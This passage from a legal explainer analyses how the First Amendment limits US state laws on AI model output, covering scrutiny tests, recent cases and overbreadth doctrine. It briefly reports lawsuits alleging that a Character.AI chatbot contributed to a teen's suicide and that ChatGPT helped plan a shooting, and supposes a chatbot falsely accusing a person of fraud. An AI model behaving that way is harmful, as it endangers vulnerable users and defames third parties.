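# Constitutional limits on US laws that regulate the outputs of AI models

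## What the First Amendment asks of a law about speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." Its text mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends the prohibition to the states, including their cities, agencies and attorneys general. This matters for artificial intelligence because states have been passing laws on model output, meaning the text, images, audio or video that an AI model produces in response to a user. Some of these laws ban certain images. Others require labels or disclosures, or prohibit developers (the companies that build models) from letting their models produce certain statements. Companies and political commentators have sued to stop several of these laws, and judges decide the suits using rules that are mostly older than the technology. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process also requires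 that people be able to tell what a law forbids.

Three hypothetical bills show how the speech rules work. The image bill would make it an offense to publish a realistic AI-generated picture of a real person committing a crime. The data bill would require every developer to publish a summary of the material it used to train its model. The chatbot bill would fine a developer whose chatbot recommends fasting as a treatment for an illness.

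A judge reviewing the image bill would ask how much protected speech it covers. Some of the pictures it covers defame the person they show, and a state may punish defamation. Others are protected satire, such as a picture of a governor robbing a bank, published the week of a tax increase. Because the bill covers both, the state would have to justify it under a demanding test.

The data bill makes a company speak rather than silencing anyone, but compelled speech also burdens the freedom to choose one's words. For this bill, the judge would ask whether the required statement is plain fact about a product or something the company could reasonably dispute.

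The chatbot bill leaves the chatbot free to advise against fasting, so the state is punishing only one side of a disagreement. If a chatbot's answers count as somebody's speech, which is contested, that kind of law is the hardest for a state to defend under the First Amendment.

### Content, viewpoint and the three levels of review

Much turns on how the judge classifies the law. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message, and courts presume it unconstitutional. A content-neutral law applies whatever the speaker has to say. A cap on the number of messages an automated account may send in an hour is content-neutral; the same cap on messages about elections is content-based. Neutral wording does not always save a law, because a judge also looks at the state's reasons for it. Once the judge has classified the law, one of three tests usually follows, which the U.S.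 Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sets out in full:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech for its content | Does the law serve a compelling interest, and is there no less restrictive way to serve it? |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law is content-neutral, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | Does the law advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary? |
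| Rational-basis review | The law restricts only unprotected speech, or no speech | Could any conceivable set of facts make the law a rational choice? |

Courts apply less strict tests to laws about advertising (*Central Hudson*) and product disclosures (*Zauderer*), each named after a case. A state defending the data bill would rely on *Zauderer*, the more lenient of the two.

Courts are most suspicious of viewpoint discrimination, a form of content regulation in which the state treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed it most recently in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while expressly allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts treated her work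 as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. Eight of nine justices disagreed, holding that Colorado could not turn her words into conduct by calling them a "treatment" and that the law let her express one view but forbade the other. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny rather than striking the law down itself, though SCOTUSblog, a site that reports on the Court, read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

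The chatbot bill as drafted would very likely fail under *Chiles*. The state could try to make it viewpoint-neutral by forbidding any advice on fasting as a treatment, for or against. Justice Elena Kagan, in a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question." She explained that courts have sometimes relaxed the test where a law poses no realistic risk that officials are suppressing ideas, and that rules for doctors' and counselors' offices may be such a case. But only two justices took that position, and the majority kept strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws. The revised bill would therefore still start at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than the current draft.

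The majority did allow for laws that affect speech only incidentally. A ban on outdoor fires does not get strict scrutiny just because it stops a protester from burning a flag, since the state's reason for the ban has nothing to do with the protest. A law may also restrict words closely tied to a separate crime. But if the state is using a statute against speech in the case at hand, it cannot defend the statute by arguing that it mostly regulates conduct.

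### How the choice of test decided *Paxton*

*Paxton* is the clearest recent example of how much the test matters, since three courts applied three different tests to the same Texas statute. The 2023 law requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and "harmful to minors," meaning obscene when judged from a minor's perspective. Adults have a right to see much of this material. A site that violates the law risks penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access.

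The federal trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. It accepted that keeping pornography from children is a compelling interest, but held that Texas had less restrictive options, such as encouraging parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and upheld the law. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and also upheld it, by six votes to three. Under that test, a state need not choose the least restrictive means, so the filtering alternative did not make the law unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that in 2004 the Court applied a stricter test to a federal law with a similar aim and found it likely unconstitutional.

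Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states' power to keep minors from material that is obscene for minors includes the ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age. In his view, adults therefore have no right to avoid the check, and the law burdens them only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that strict scrutiny applied because Texas had defined a class of speech by its content and directly burdened adults' access to it, though she added that the law might well survive. The two sides also disagreed about how hard strict scrutiny is to satisfy. The majority described it as fatal in practice except in extraordinary circumstances, and counted only one First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and survived it. That law banned aiding foreign terrorist groups.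 The dissenters considered strict scrutiny highly rigorous but not fatal in practice.

A Harvard Law Review comment, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, argues that the ruling can hardly extend beyond sexual speech, because no other kind of speech is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. In 2011 the Court refused to let California treat violent video games that way. Eidelman (2025), one of the lawyers who lost the case, reads the decision just as narrowly in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

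Others are more worried. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, warns of "doctrinal drift" unless lower courts confine the *Paxton* decision to its facts. In *netchoice*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis see a June 2026 appeals ruling in favor of Ohio's law on minors and social media as a sign that age checks are already spreading beyond pornography.

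The opinion's text better supports the narrow reading. The majority conceded in a footnote that for fully protected speech, it makes no difference whether a law bans the speech or only burdens it. So *Paxton* should help a state that wants to require age checks on a chatbot that produces sexual material obscene for minors, but it should give almost no support to the image bill, because political satire is protected for adults and minors alike.

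### Speech outside the First Amendment's protection

A state has a far easier time when its law covers only speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. The main categories are these:

- Obscenity: sexual material that fails the Supreme Court's three-part *Miller* test.
- Child sexual abuse material: sexual images made with real children.
- Defamation: a false statement of fact that injures someone's reputation, made with the degree of fault the law requires.
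- Fraud: a deliberate lie told to get money or some other advantage out of the person deceived.
- True threats: a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against someone.
- Incitement: speech intended to produce imminent lawless action, and likely to do so.
- Speech integral to crime: words that help carry out an offense, such as an offer to sell contraband.

Courts rarely add to the list of unprotected categories of speech. In *Chiles* the justices called the exceptions few and narrowly drawn, and required "persuasive" historical evidence from any state that wants a new one. A state also may not create a new exception by generalizing from existing ones. In 2012 the federal government argued from the laws on fraud and defamation that false statements in general were unprotected, and lost. There can be no long tradition of regulating synthetic pictures as such, so a picture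 does not lose protection because a model made it, or because the scene never happened. A legislature that wants the easy test to apply has to limit its ban to one of the existing categories. Even within a category, it may not discriminate by viewpoint. The Court has struck down a rule that punished only some fighting words (face-to-face insults likely to start a brawl) according to the view they expressed.

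### What a challenger can ask for, and how soon

Someone who plans to say what a law arguably forbids, and who faces a credible threat of enforcement, can sue before being prosecuted. The suit can be a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid in general. In speech cases, the challenger must then show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones, which is the overbreadth test. The challengers in *Paxton* failed this test when they complained that Texas might force sites to check ages even for their innocent pages, because they had not tried to show how many sites would separate those pages from the others if they could.

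An as-applied challenge claims only that a law is invalid on the facts of one case. Chiles brought one, and conceded that Colorado's law had many valid applications, including its ban on physical "therapies." Such a challenge is easier to prove than one to the whole law, but it usually wins less. In September 2026, a federal judge held that Montana could not enforce its law on AI-generated images against one former state lawmaker and his political committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, Yellowstone Public Radio). Such a ruling does not bar the state from enforcing the law against others.

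Lawsuits take years, so challengers usually ask at once for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case continues. The judge weighs how likely the challenger is to win the case, whether the challenger will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to the other side, and the public interest. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), opposing one such request, quoted the Supreme Court's description of the order as an "extraordinary remedy." Irreparable harm seems easy to show in speech cases, because the Court has said that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury."

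Delay can undo that. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic media showing a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The remaining challenger, a state legislator who had voted for the law, had waited sixteen months. Colloton reasoned that the Supreme Court's line about minimal periods came from cases without any delay, and that even speakers must show reasonable diligence.

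Minnesota soon used the argument about delay again. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on July 27, 2026 over the state's ban on nudification, the use of software to make a realistic nude or sexual image from an ordinary picture of a real person. The governor had signed the law on May 7, and it took effect on August 1. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026), citing the deepfake case, refused an emergency order in July, and in September it refused a preliminary injunction. The court said the wait "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm," as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objected that the court had let a delay of less than three months override the rule that even minimal losses of speech are irreparable harm. The objection has some force,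 because the delay in the deepfake case was sixteen months under a law already in force, while xAI spent twelve weeks preparing a suit against a law that had not yet taken effect. But the judge also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, so the ruling did not rest on delay alone.

Judge Donovan Frank did not decide whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and xAI gave notice of an appeal. The deepfake law's validity is also undecided, and the legislator may still win a permanent injunction, to which different considerations apply. In March 2026, however, a judge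 refused to block California's law on training-data summaries because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That ruling is also provisional, but it assesses the strength of the claim. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals."

### Section 230

Courts can invalidate some state laws without reaching the First Amendment. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that Congress can amend or repeal, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects the service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. If the image bill fined social networks for fake crime pictures that their users post, a network could argue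 that the fine treats it as the publisher of those pictures. A judge who agreed could void that part of the bill without ruling on the First Amendment, since courts prefer to settle a case on a statute when they can. Because the protection covers only what others provide, a developer whose own model composed the offending answer has a much harder time claiming it than a platform that hosted a user's post.

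## Whether a model's output is protected speech

All the tests described so far apply to laws that regulate speech. If a chatbot's answers are nobody's speech, a state needs only a rational reason to restrict them. The chatbot bill on fasting would then probably survive, although it very likely fails if the answers are somebody's speech.

An AI model cannot itself claim a right to free speech. A federal appeals court remarked in 1983 that a talking cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights, and a federal judge in Florida cited that remark in a 2025 case about a chatbot. The right must belong to the developer, the user who writes the prompt, or the person who reads the output, who is often the same user. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) describes a lively debate among scholars over all three possibilities.

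### The developer's claim

The developer's argument starts from the fact that companies have speech rights. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, accepts this but argues that a company's rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so it can claim an output as its speech only if one of those people could. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, wants legislatures to be able to pass safety rules that limit what models can produce.

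The argument's next premise is that developers' choices shape the output. Developers select the training data, have people rate sample answers, and write system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) compares this to founding a newspaper and hiring its reporters. In a suit against Colorado, xAI calls developing a model an "expressive act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). But a decision can influence speech without being speech itself. Volokh and colleagues concede that a company's hiring and firing also affect what it says, and that the First Amendment presumably does not protect every such decision. Salib thinks rating a model's answers is more like rejecting a faulty brake shoe on an assembly line.

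The developer must also show that these choices make the output its own message, which is the weakest part of the argument. The developer of a general-purpose model is trying to build something that can discuss almost anything, whereas the designer of a political video game tries to make the whole game convey a message. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, and Salib supposes that no engineer at OpenAI has anything to say on that subject. He argues that giving the model good values does not make its output the developer's message either. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer," the mother, who may not even like Aunt Jennifer, has not said it.

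Austin and Levy (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Speech Certainty* with a different argument, that words are speech only if the speaker knows for certain what they are at the moment of speaking. Their main example is a website that accepts only pictures of plums. One programmer writes a rule that publishes any image that is at least 70% purple. The rule is right about plums only 78% of the time, but she knows exactly what it will do, so the resulting collection is her speech. A second programmer trains a machine-learning model that is right 88% of the time, but she did not write its rules and cannot fully explain them. She cannot know what the site will publish, so what it publishes is not her speech. Austin and Levy deal mostly with algorithms that rank, recommend and remove posts, but they apply their conclusion to AI companies too.

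Some argue that the First Amendment protects speech only if the speaker knows what he or she is saying. They find this principle in the amendment's text, history and purposes, but acknowledge that nobody had needed to state it before, which weakens their case. If every earlier speaker had this knowledge, earlier court decisions cannot show that it was the reason for protecting the speech.

The strength of the developer's claim also depends on the output. It is weak for the rootworm answer and much stronger when a small team has carefully tuned a model to express the team's views. Volokh and colleagues call the question hard and doubt that courts need to answer it, because users have their own claims.

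### The user's claim

People use models to draft, edit and illustrate things they later publish. The argument for treating the output as their speech has two premises. The first is that the First Amendment protects tools for making speech as well as the finished speech. Volokh and colleagues cite appeals court decisions that protect people who film the police in public, because the footage lets them say something later. The second premise is that a model is such a tool, because its user decides what to ask for, much as a camera's owner decides what to film. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, has likewise called AI "the person's instrument."

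Salib replies that asking for something is different from writing it. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, Betty is the author, and any mistake about the recipe is Betty's. A more detailed request narrows what Betty can write but does not make Amber the author. Salib accepts that Amber would make the poem her own speech by chanting it in the street. Similarly, a user who reads a model's slogan and posts it adopts it as their own speech.

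The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns laws that restrict what a model may generate before anyone has adopted the output. Salib gives the example of a rule blocking the release of a model that outputs the formula for a new chemical weapon. Such a rule need not stop anyone who already has the formula from publishing it. He accepts that the First Amendment has some bearing on such laws, because regulating tools for speech indirectly burdens speech, but he thinks courts should apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

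That argument seems right for rules about a model's security or electricity use, but less convincing for a law that singles out outputs by subject. A state that required every camera to blur politicians' faces would be regulating a tool, but because of what the pictures show, which is the usual reason for strict scrutiny.

### The listener's claim

Volokh and colleagues think the best argument for protection rests on the reader's rights. It has three premises.

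The First Amendment protects receiving information as well as sending it. In 1965, the Supreme Court relied on the addressee's rights when it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Salib agrees that listeners have rights but considers them much weaker than speakers' rights. He cites a 1972 case in which the Court let the government exclude a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. But that case depended heavily on the government's power over immigration, so it has little bearing on a state that censors a chatbot.

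The argument also depends on listeners having this right even when the speaker has none. Americans have a right to read propaganda from foreign governments and the works of dead writers such as Aristotle, although neither foreign governments nor the dead have First Amendment rights. The law professor Lawrence Lessig has pointed to a 2011 decision that upheld a ban on election spending by some foreigners, even though Americans might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues answer that special rules govern foreigners' participation in elections.

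The third premise, that the output is speech at all, is the most contested. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the listener argument perhaps the most compelling, but objects that a falling tree does not become a speaker because someone hears it. It argues that speech requires intention, so protection covers human speech that a person amplifies through a model, but does not cover output merely because someone reads it. Austin and Levy similarly imagine an environmental group that tries to stop a highway by claiming a right to hear the wind in the trees. By contrast, the *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech advocacy group, argues that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever the technology.

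FIRE has the stronger argument, because developers train models on human writing so that people will understand the output, while nobody designed the wind to be understood. Austin and Levy themselves admit that machine output is a much closer question. Their position is also troubling because, if output is wholly outside the First Amendment, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize the legislature, and no reader could object on free-speech grounds. Salib avoids this result because his approach would let listeners sue, though under a weaker test.

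Most of the recent replies that favor protection stress this danger. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, compares the two regimes and argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers a model may give. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying protection would remove human agency from a new form of communication. Critics fear that companies would use a right to speak through their models to defeat privacy and consumer-protection laws. This worry is serious if every such law has to pass strict scrutiny, but protection would not excuse fraud or defamation, and a law that burdens speech only incidentally would face an easier test.

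### What the courts have said

The older cases concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged federal rules that required a license to export encryption software, including by posting it online. Two appeals courts held that source code is expression, although the opinion in Bernstein's case lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear it. In 2001 a third appeals court held that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech too. But it upheld an order against posting the program, applying intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed.

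These decisions help developers less than the phrase "code is speech" suggests. They protect text that a programmer wrote and other programmers can read. No one writes the billions of numbers inside a trained model, and a law on chatbot answers regulates the model's output.

The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, but did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wrote that if people at a platform decide to remove posts that support some position, an algorithm that finds those posts carries out their choice. She contrasted this with a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts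 and let a large language model determine which posts those are. She asked whether any human being had made an expressive choice in that case, and left the question open. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, doubted whether decisions that an algorithm's own programmers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones.

These remarks don't settle the matter, and all of them are about sorting other people's posts. Sorting came up again in August 2026, when a federal court in San Jose refused to block SB 976, a California law on social media feeds for minors. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a sharply critical account, the court treated a platform's decision to block posts as protected but its decision to recommend them as unprotected. The ruling does not directly apply to chatbots, which compose new text,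 but it shows a court denying First Amendment protection to some of what algorithms do.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* directly addressed chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She blamed Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional roles. Her son had been talking to one that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive.

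In May 2025 Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert its customers' rights, but she questioned whether there was any speech for users to receive. The companies had compared the chatbot to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which involve protected speech. Conway replied that they had not explained how the chatbot resembled either one, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." Citing Barrett's concurrence, she found the output closer to Barrett's example of owners who leave the decision to a language model. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and most of the suit went ahead.

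Conway doubted that the output was speech but did not hold that it wasn't, and critics thought even her doubt was wrong. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) accuses her of reaching her conclusion "in the teeth of law and logic," and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling unfortunate. One weakness in her reasoning is that Barrett was asking whether a platform speaks when it leaves a decision to software. That question bears on the developer's claim, but Conway had just allowed the company to raise the listener's claim, which does not depend on anyone at the company having made an expressive choice.

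No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and it binds no other judge. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually cannot appeal immediately, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE's brief had urged Conway to allow an early appeal. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. Conway's court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the settlement covered several families' suits, that its terms were undisclosed, and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

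The same argument is now before another federal court. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

### Three test cases

Suppose a user has a model make a video of a governor singing about her own tax increase, watches it, and posts it as a joke. Under every theory above, the posted video is the user's speech. The model was the user's tool, and even on Salib's view the user adopted the video by posting it. The video also seems to pass Austin and Levy's test, because the user knew what it contained before sharing it.

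Courts have mostly assumed that images and videos people make with AI and share are protected speech. When a federal court struck down California's election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, it emphasized that the protection for satire and parody extends to new technologies, according to FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026). The lawmaker who won the Montana case was also defending images that he and his committee had chosen to send to voters. Disputes over such material are therefore usually about whether the law is narrow enough. Whether the model's output is itself protected speech becomes an issue only if a state bars a model from generating the material.

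Whether an output is speech can depend on where it goes as well as on what it contains. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, might send another machine a command to delete a customer database. No person reads the command, so there is no listener, and neither the developer nor the user is trying to tell anyone anything. A state can punish the deletion as it would if a person had typed the command. But if a student asks a chatbot how to delete a database and it displays the same command, the listener's claim applies because the student is reading it to learn something.

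The theories diverge most over what chatbots say to people. For example, a chatbot asked for a list of local architects might falsely add that one of them went to prison for fraud. If the answer is protected speech, the architect can still sue. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, considers AI output likely protected but still subject to defamation law. The architect would have to prove fault, however. A private person must show at least negligence, and a public figure must show "actual malice," which means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding the risk. If the answer is nobody's speech, a state could make the developer pay for every such error regardless of fault, as it can for a defective product. This would also affect readers, because the developer would have good reason to stop its chatbot from discussing real people at all.

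Fault is difficult to prove in a defamation case when no person wrote or read the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines a libel suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who wants to prove actual malice partly with output from Google's chatbot that allegedly incriminates the company. But if the chatbot did produce fabricated claims about Starbuck, its output about Google is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew.

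## Laws that reach too much lawful speech (overbreadth)

A court can void an entire law as overbroad, but only if the law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its "plainly legitimate sweep," meaning everything it may validly forbid. A ban on harmful AI-generated images will usually cover some harmless ones too, and that alone does not make the ban unconstitutional.

Los Angeles airport officials wanted to stop solicitation at the airport, but they banned all "First Amendment activities" there. FIRE calls the rule "comically overbroad" because it covered speaking and wearing a campaign button. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in 1987.

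When the answer is less obvious, a judge takes four steps:

1. Construe the statute, because nobody can tell whether a law covers too much without knowing what it covers.
2. Identify the lawful applications, such as punishing fraud.
3. Identify the applications that would violate the First Amendment.
4. Decide whether the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the lawful ones.

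### Why a guilty person may raise it

Normally, a person whom the state may punish under a law cannot defend themselves by arguing that the law would be unconstitutional if applied to someone else. Overbreadth is an exception. A cartoonist who reads a broad ban and decides not to publish a lawful drawing will not be prosecuted and may never sue, so courts let someone who did break the law challenge it on behalf of people it deterred from lawful speech.

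The U.S. Supreme Court's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) set limits on this exception. Oklahoma barred many state employees from taking part in partisan politics. Officials charged three employees with campaigning among coworkers for their boss's re-election. The three conceded that the state could punish that, but objected that it also applied the law to political buttons and bumper stickers. The Court upheld the law five to four. Justice Byron White wrote that overbreadth must "not only be real, but substantial as well," particularly where a law regulates conduct as well as speech. He accepted that the restriction on buttons might be invalid, but thought courts could decide that in a case about buttons. Later decisions also require substantial overbreadth when a law regulates speech alone.

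White called the doctrine "strong medicine" because a successful challenge stops the state from enforcing the law against anyone, including people it could properly punish, until the law is narrowed. If a court voids a deepfake law because it covers satire, the state can't use that law against swindlers either. Courts therefore try less drastic remedies first, such as reading the law narrowly or striking out only part of it.

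### A ban on pictures that failed the test

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) is a useful model for challenges to bans on AI images, because the law at issue banned depictions rather than acts. Congress was targeting "crush videos," sexual fetish videos that show women slowly crushing small animals. But the 1999 statute covered any commercial depiction of someone intentionally wounding or killing a living animal, if the act was illegal where someone made, sold or possessed the depiction. Robert Stevens was sentenced to 37 months in prison for selling videos of dogfights.

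Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight justices, reasoned that the words "wounded" and "killed" do not imply cruelty. And because all hunting is illegal in the District of Columbia, the statute covered any hunting magazine sold there, even if the hunt was lawful where it took place. Roberts also noted that, by the estimates before the Court, hunting magazines alone had sales of $135 million a year, against about $1 million for crush videos. The Court struck down the statute without deciding whether Congress could ban crush videos alone.

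The government had offered two defenses that a state defending an AI law would also think of. First, the statute exempted depictions with "serious" value, such as political, journalistic or artistic value. Roberts answered that most of what people say to one another has no serious value, but the First Amendment still protects it. Second, the government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty. Roberts refused to rely on this promise. He noted that in 1999 the executive branch had said it would apply the law only to sexual material, yet it had prosecuted Stevens over videos of dogfights.

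In *Broadrick*, by contrast, official interpretations helped save the law. They came from the state personnel board's circular and a formal opinion of the attorney general, and the law's wording allowed them. A state attorney general who wants to save a broad AI law should therefore have a better chance with a formal interpretation than with a promise in a brief to enforce the law with restraint.

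Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter in *Stevens*, would have read "animal cruelty" to exclude hunting. He also wrote that challengers must prove overbreadth with real-world conduct rather than "fanciful hypotheticals."

### How overbreadth differs from narrow tailoring and vagueness

Narrow tailoring concerns the fit between a law and its goal. The appeals court in Stevens's case had struck down the same statute on that ground. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the ban was not the least restrictive way to prevent cruelty to animals. The Supreme Court instead asked how much protected speech the ban covered.

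Under strict scrutiny the government must justify its law, while a challenger who claims overbreadth must show that the law covers too much. Challengers therefore have a reason to argue that a law is not narrowly tailored when they can. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. It still held California's election deepfake law invalid on its face, because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, would not work.

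Vagueness concerns a law's clarity, so a clear law can still be overbroad, as a ban on all pictures of living people would be. The two doctrines also have different rules for challengers whose own conduct the law clearly covers. The employees in *Broadrick* easily lost their vagueness claim, partly because they admitted that their conduct was in the law's "hard core," so doubt about its outer edges did not affect them. They could still argue that the law covered too much speech by other people, although they lost that argument too.

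### What *Hansen* and *Moody* changed

Helaman Hansen falsely told immigrants that they could become US citizens by having an American adult adopt them. A jury convicted him of fraud and of "encouraging or inducing" two people to overstay their visas for his own financial gain. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the encouragement convictions because it considered the law overbroad. It had read the verbs in their conversational sense, which includes to "inspire with hope," according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court narrowly interprets ban on “encouraging or inducing” immigrants to remain* (2023). On that reading, the law could make it a crime to urge an undocumented neighbor to stay.

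The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) by seven votes to two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules That Statutory Criminalization of Encouraging or Inducing Illegal Immigration* (2023), Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "encourages or induces" as legal terms for intentionally soliciting or assisting a specific unlawful act. Under that reading, the law could validly be applied to smuggling people and supplying counterfeit documents, among other acts. The list of unconstitutional applications was "pretty much blank," since Hansen could not name one prosecution in 70 years that involved protected speech. Anyone with a stronger case could still bring an as-applied challenge.

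Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that ordinary people will see only the statute's broad words. She also pointed out that the government had read the law much more broadly in the past, as the Reporters Committee's *United States v. Hansen* (2023) notes.

*Hansen* gives states only limited help in defending AI laws. Barrett could read the statute narrowly because its verbs had a long history in criminal law, which is also true of "defraud" but not of "generate." The statute was also federal, and state courts do not have to follow a federal court's narrow reading of a state law. Finally, 70 years without a prosecution for protected speech is good evidence that a law does little harm to speech, but a new AI law's record is too short to provide more than very little evidence.

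The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) gave challengers more to prove in a facial challenge. The lower courts had examined how the Florida and Texas laws on content moderation applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that this was not enough. The courts also had to ask whether the laws covered direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, or payments between friends on Venmo. They then had to decide which applications were unconstitutional and compare them with the rest. Neither appeals court had done this, so the justices sent both cases back.

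Kagan also stated the last step more strictly than White had, writing that a law is struck down only if its unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh" its constitutional ones. A law that is unconstitutional in a third of its applications could be substantially overbroad under White's wording but not under hers. She presented her wording as the existing test, and the Ninth Circuit has since used it in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

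That case was an earlier stage of the dispute over SB 976, California's law on feeds for minors. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, lost its facial challenge to the restriction on personalized feeds because it had not built a record of everything the restriction covered. The judges acknowledged that current doctrine may make such a showing "unrealistic." But NetChoice won its challenge to a default setting that hides "like" counts from minors, because the court thought the setting worked the same way on every site.

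A 2026 comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, argues that this inconsistency rewards bad drafting. If California had written "feedback" instead of mentioning likes, the court might have demanded a full record, and the provision might have survived.

Broader wording also carries a risk for the state because it gives challengers more unconstitutional applications to count. That helps only challengers who can afford to prove them. In a separate 2026 case, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the trial judge had blocked an entire California online child-safety law. The Ninth Circuit found NetChoice unlikely to win its facial challenge to the law's definition of the businesses it covers.

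A company attacking an AI image law would therefore need evidence about photo editors, film-effects software and phone cameras as well as its own image generator. The company would also be wise to add an as-applied claim in case the facial one fails. Justice Clarence Thomas would go further than *Moody* did. In *Hansen* he urged the Court to reconsider the overbreadth doctrine, and in *Moody* he called facial challenges "fundamentally at odds with Article III," the part of the Constitution that defines the courts' powers, according to Hudson's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

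### A worked example: the consent bill

Suppose a state passes this bill: "No person may use an AI model to generate a realistic image of an identifiable person without that person's consent."

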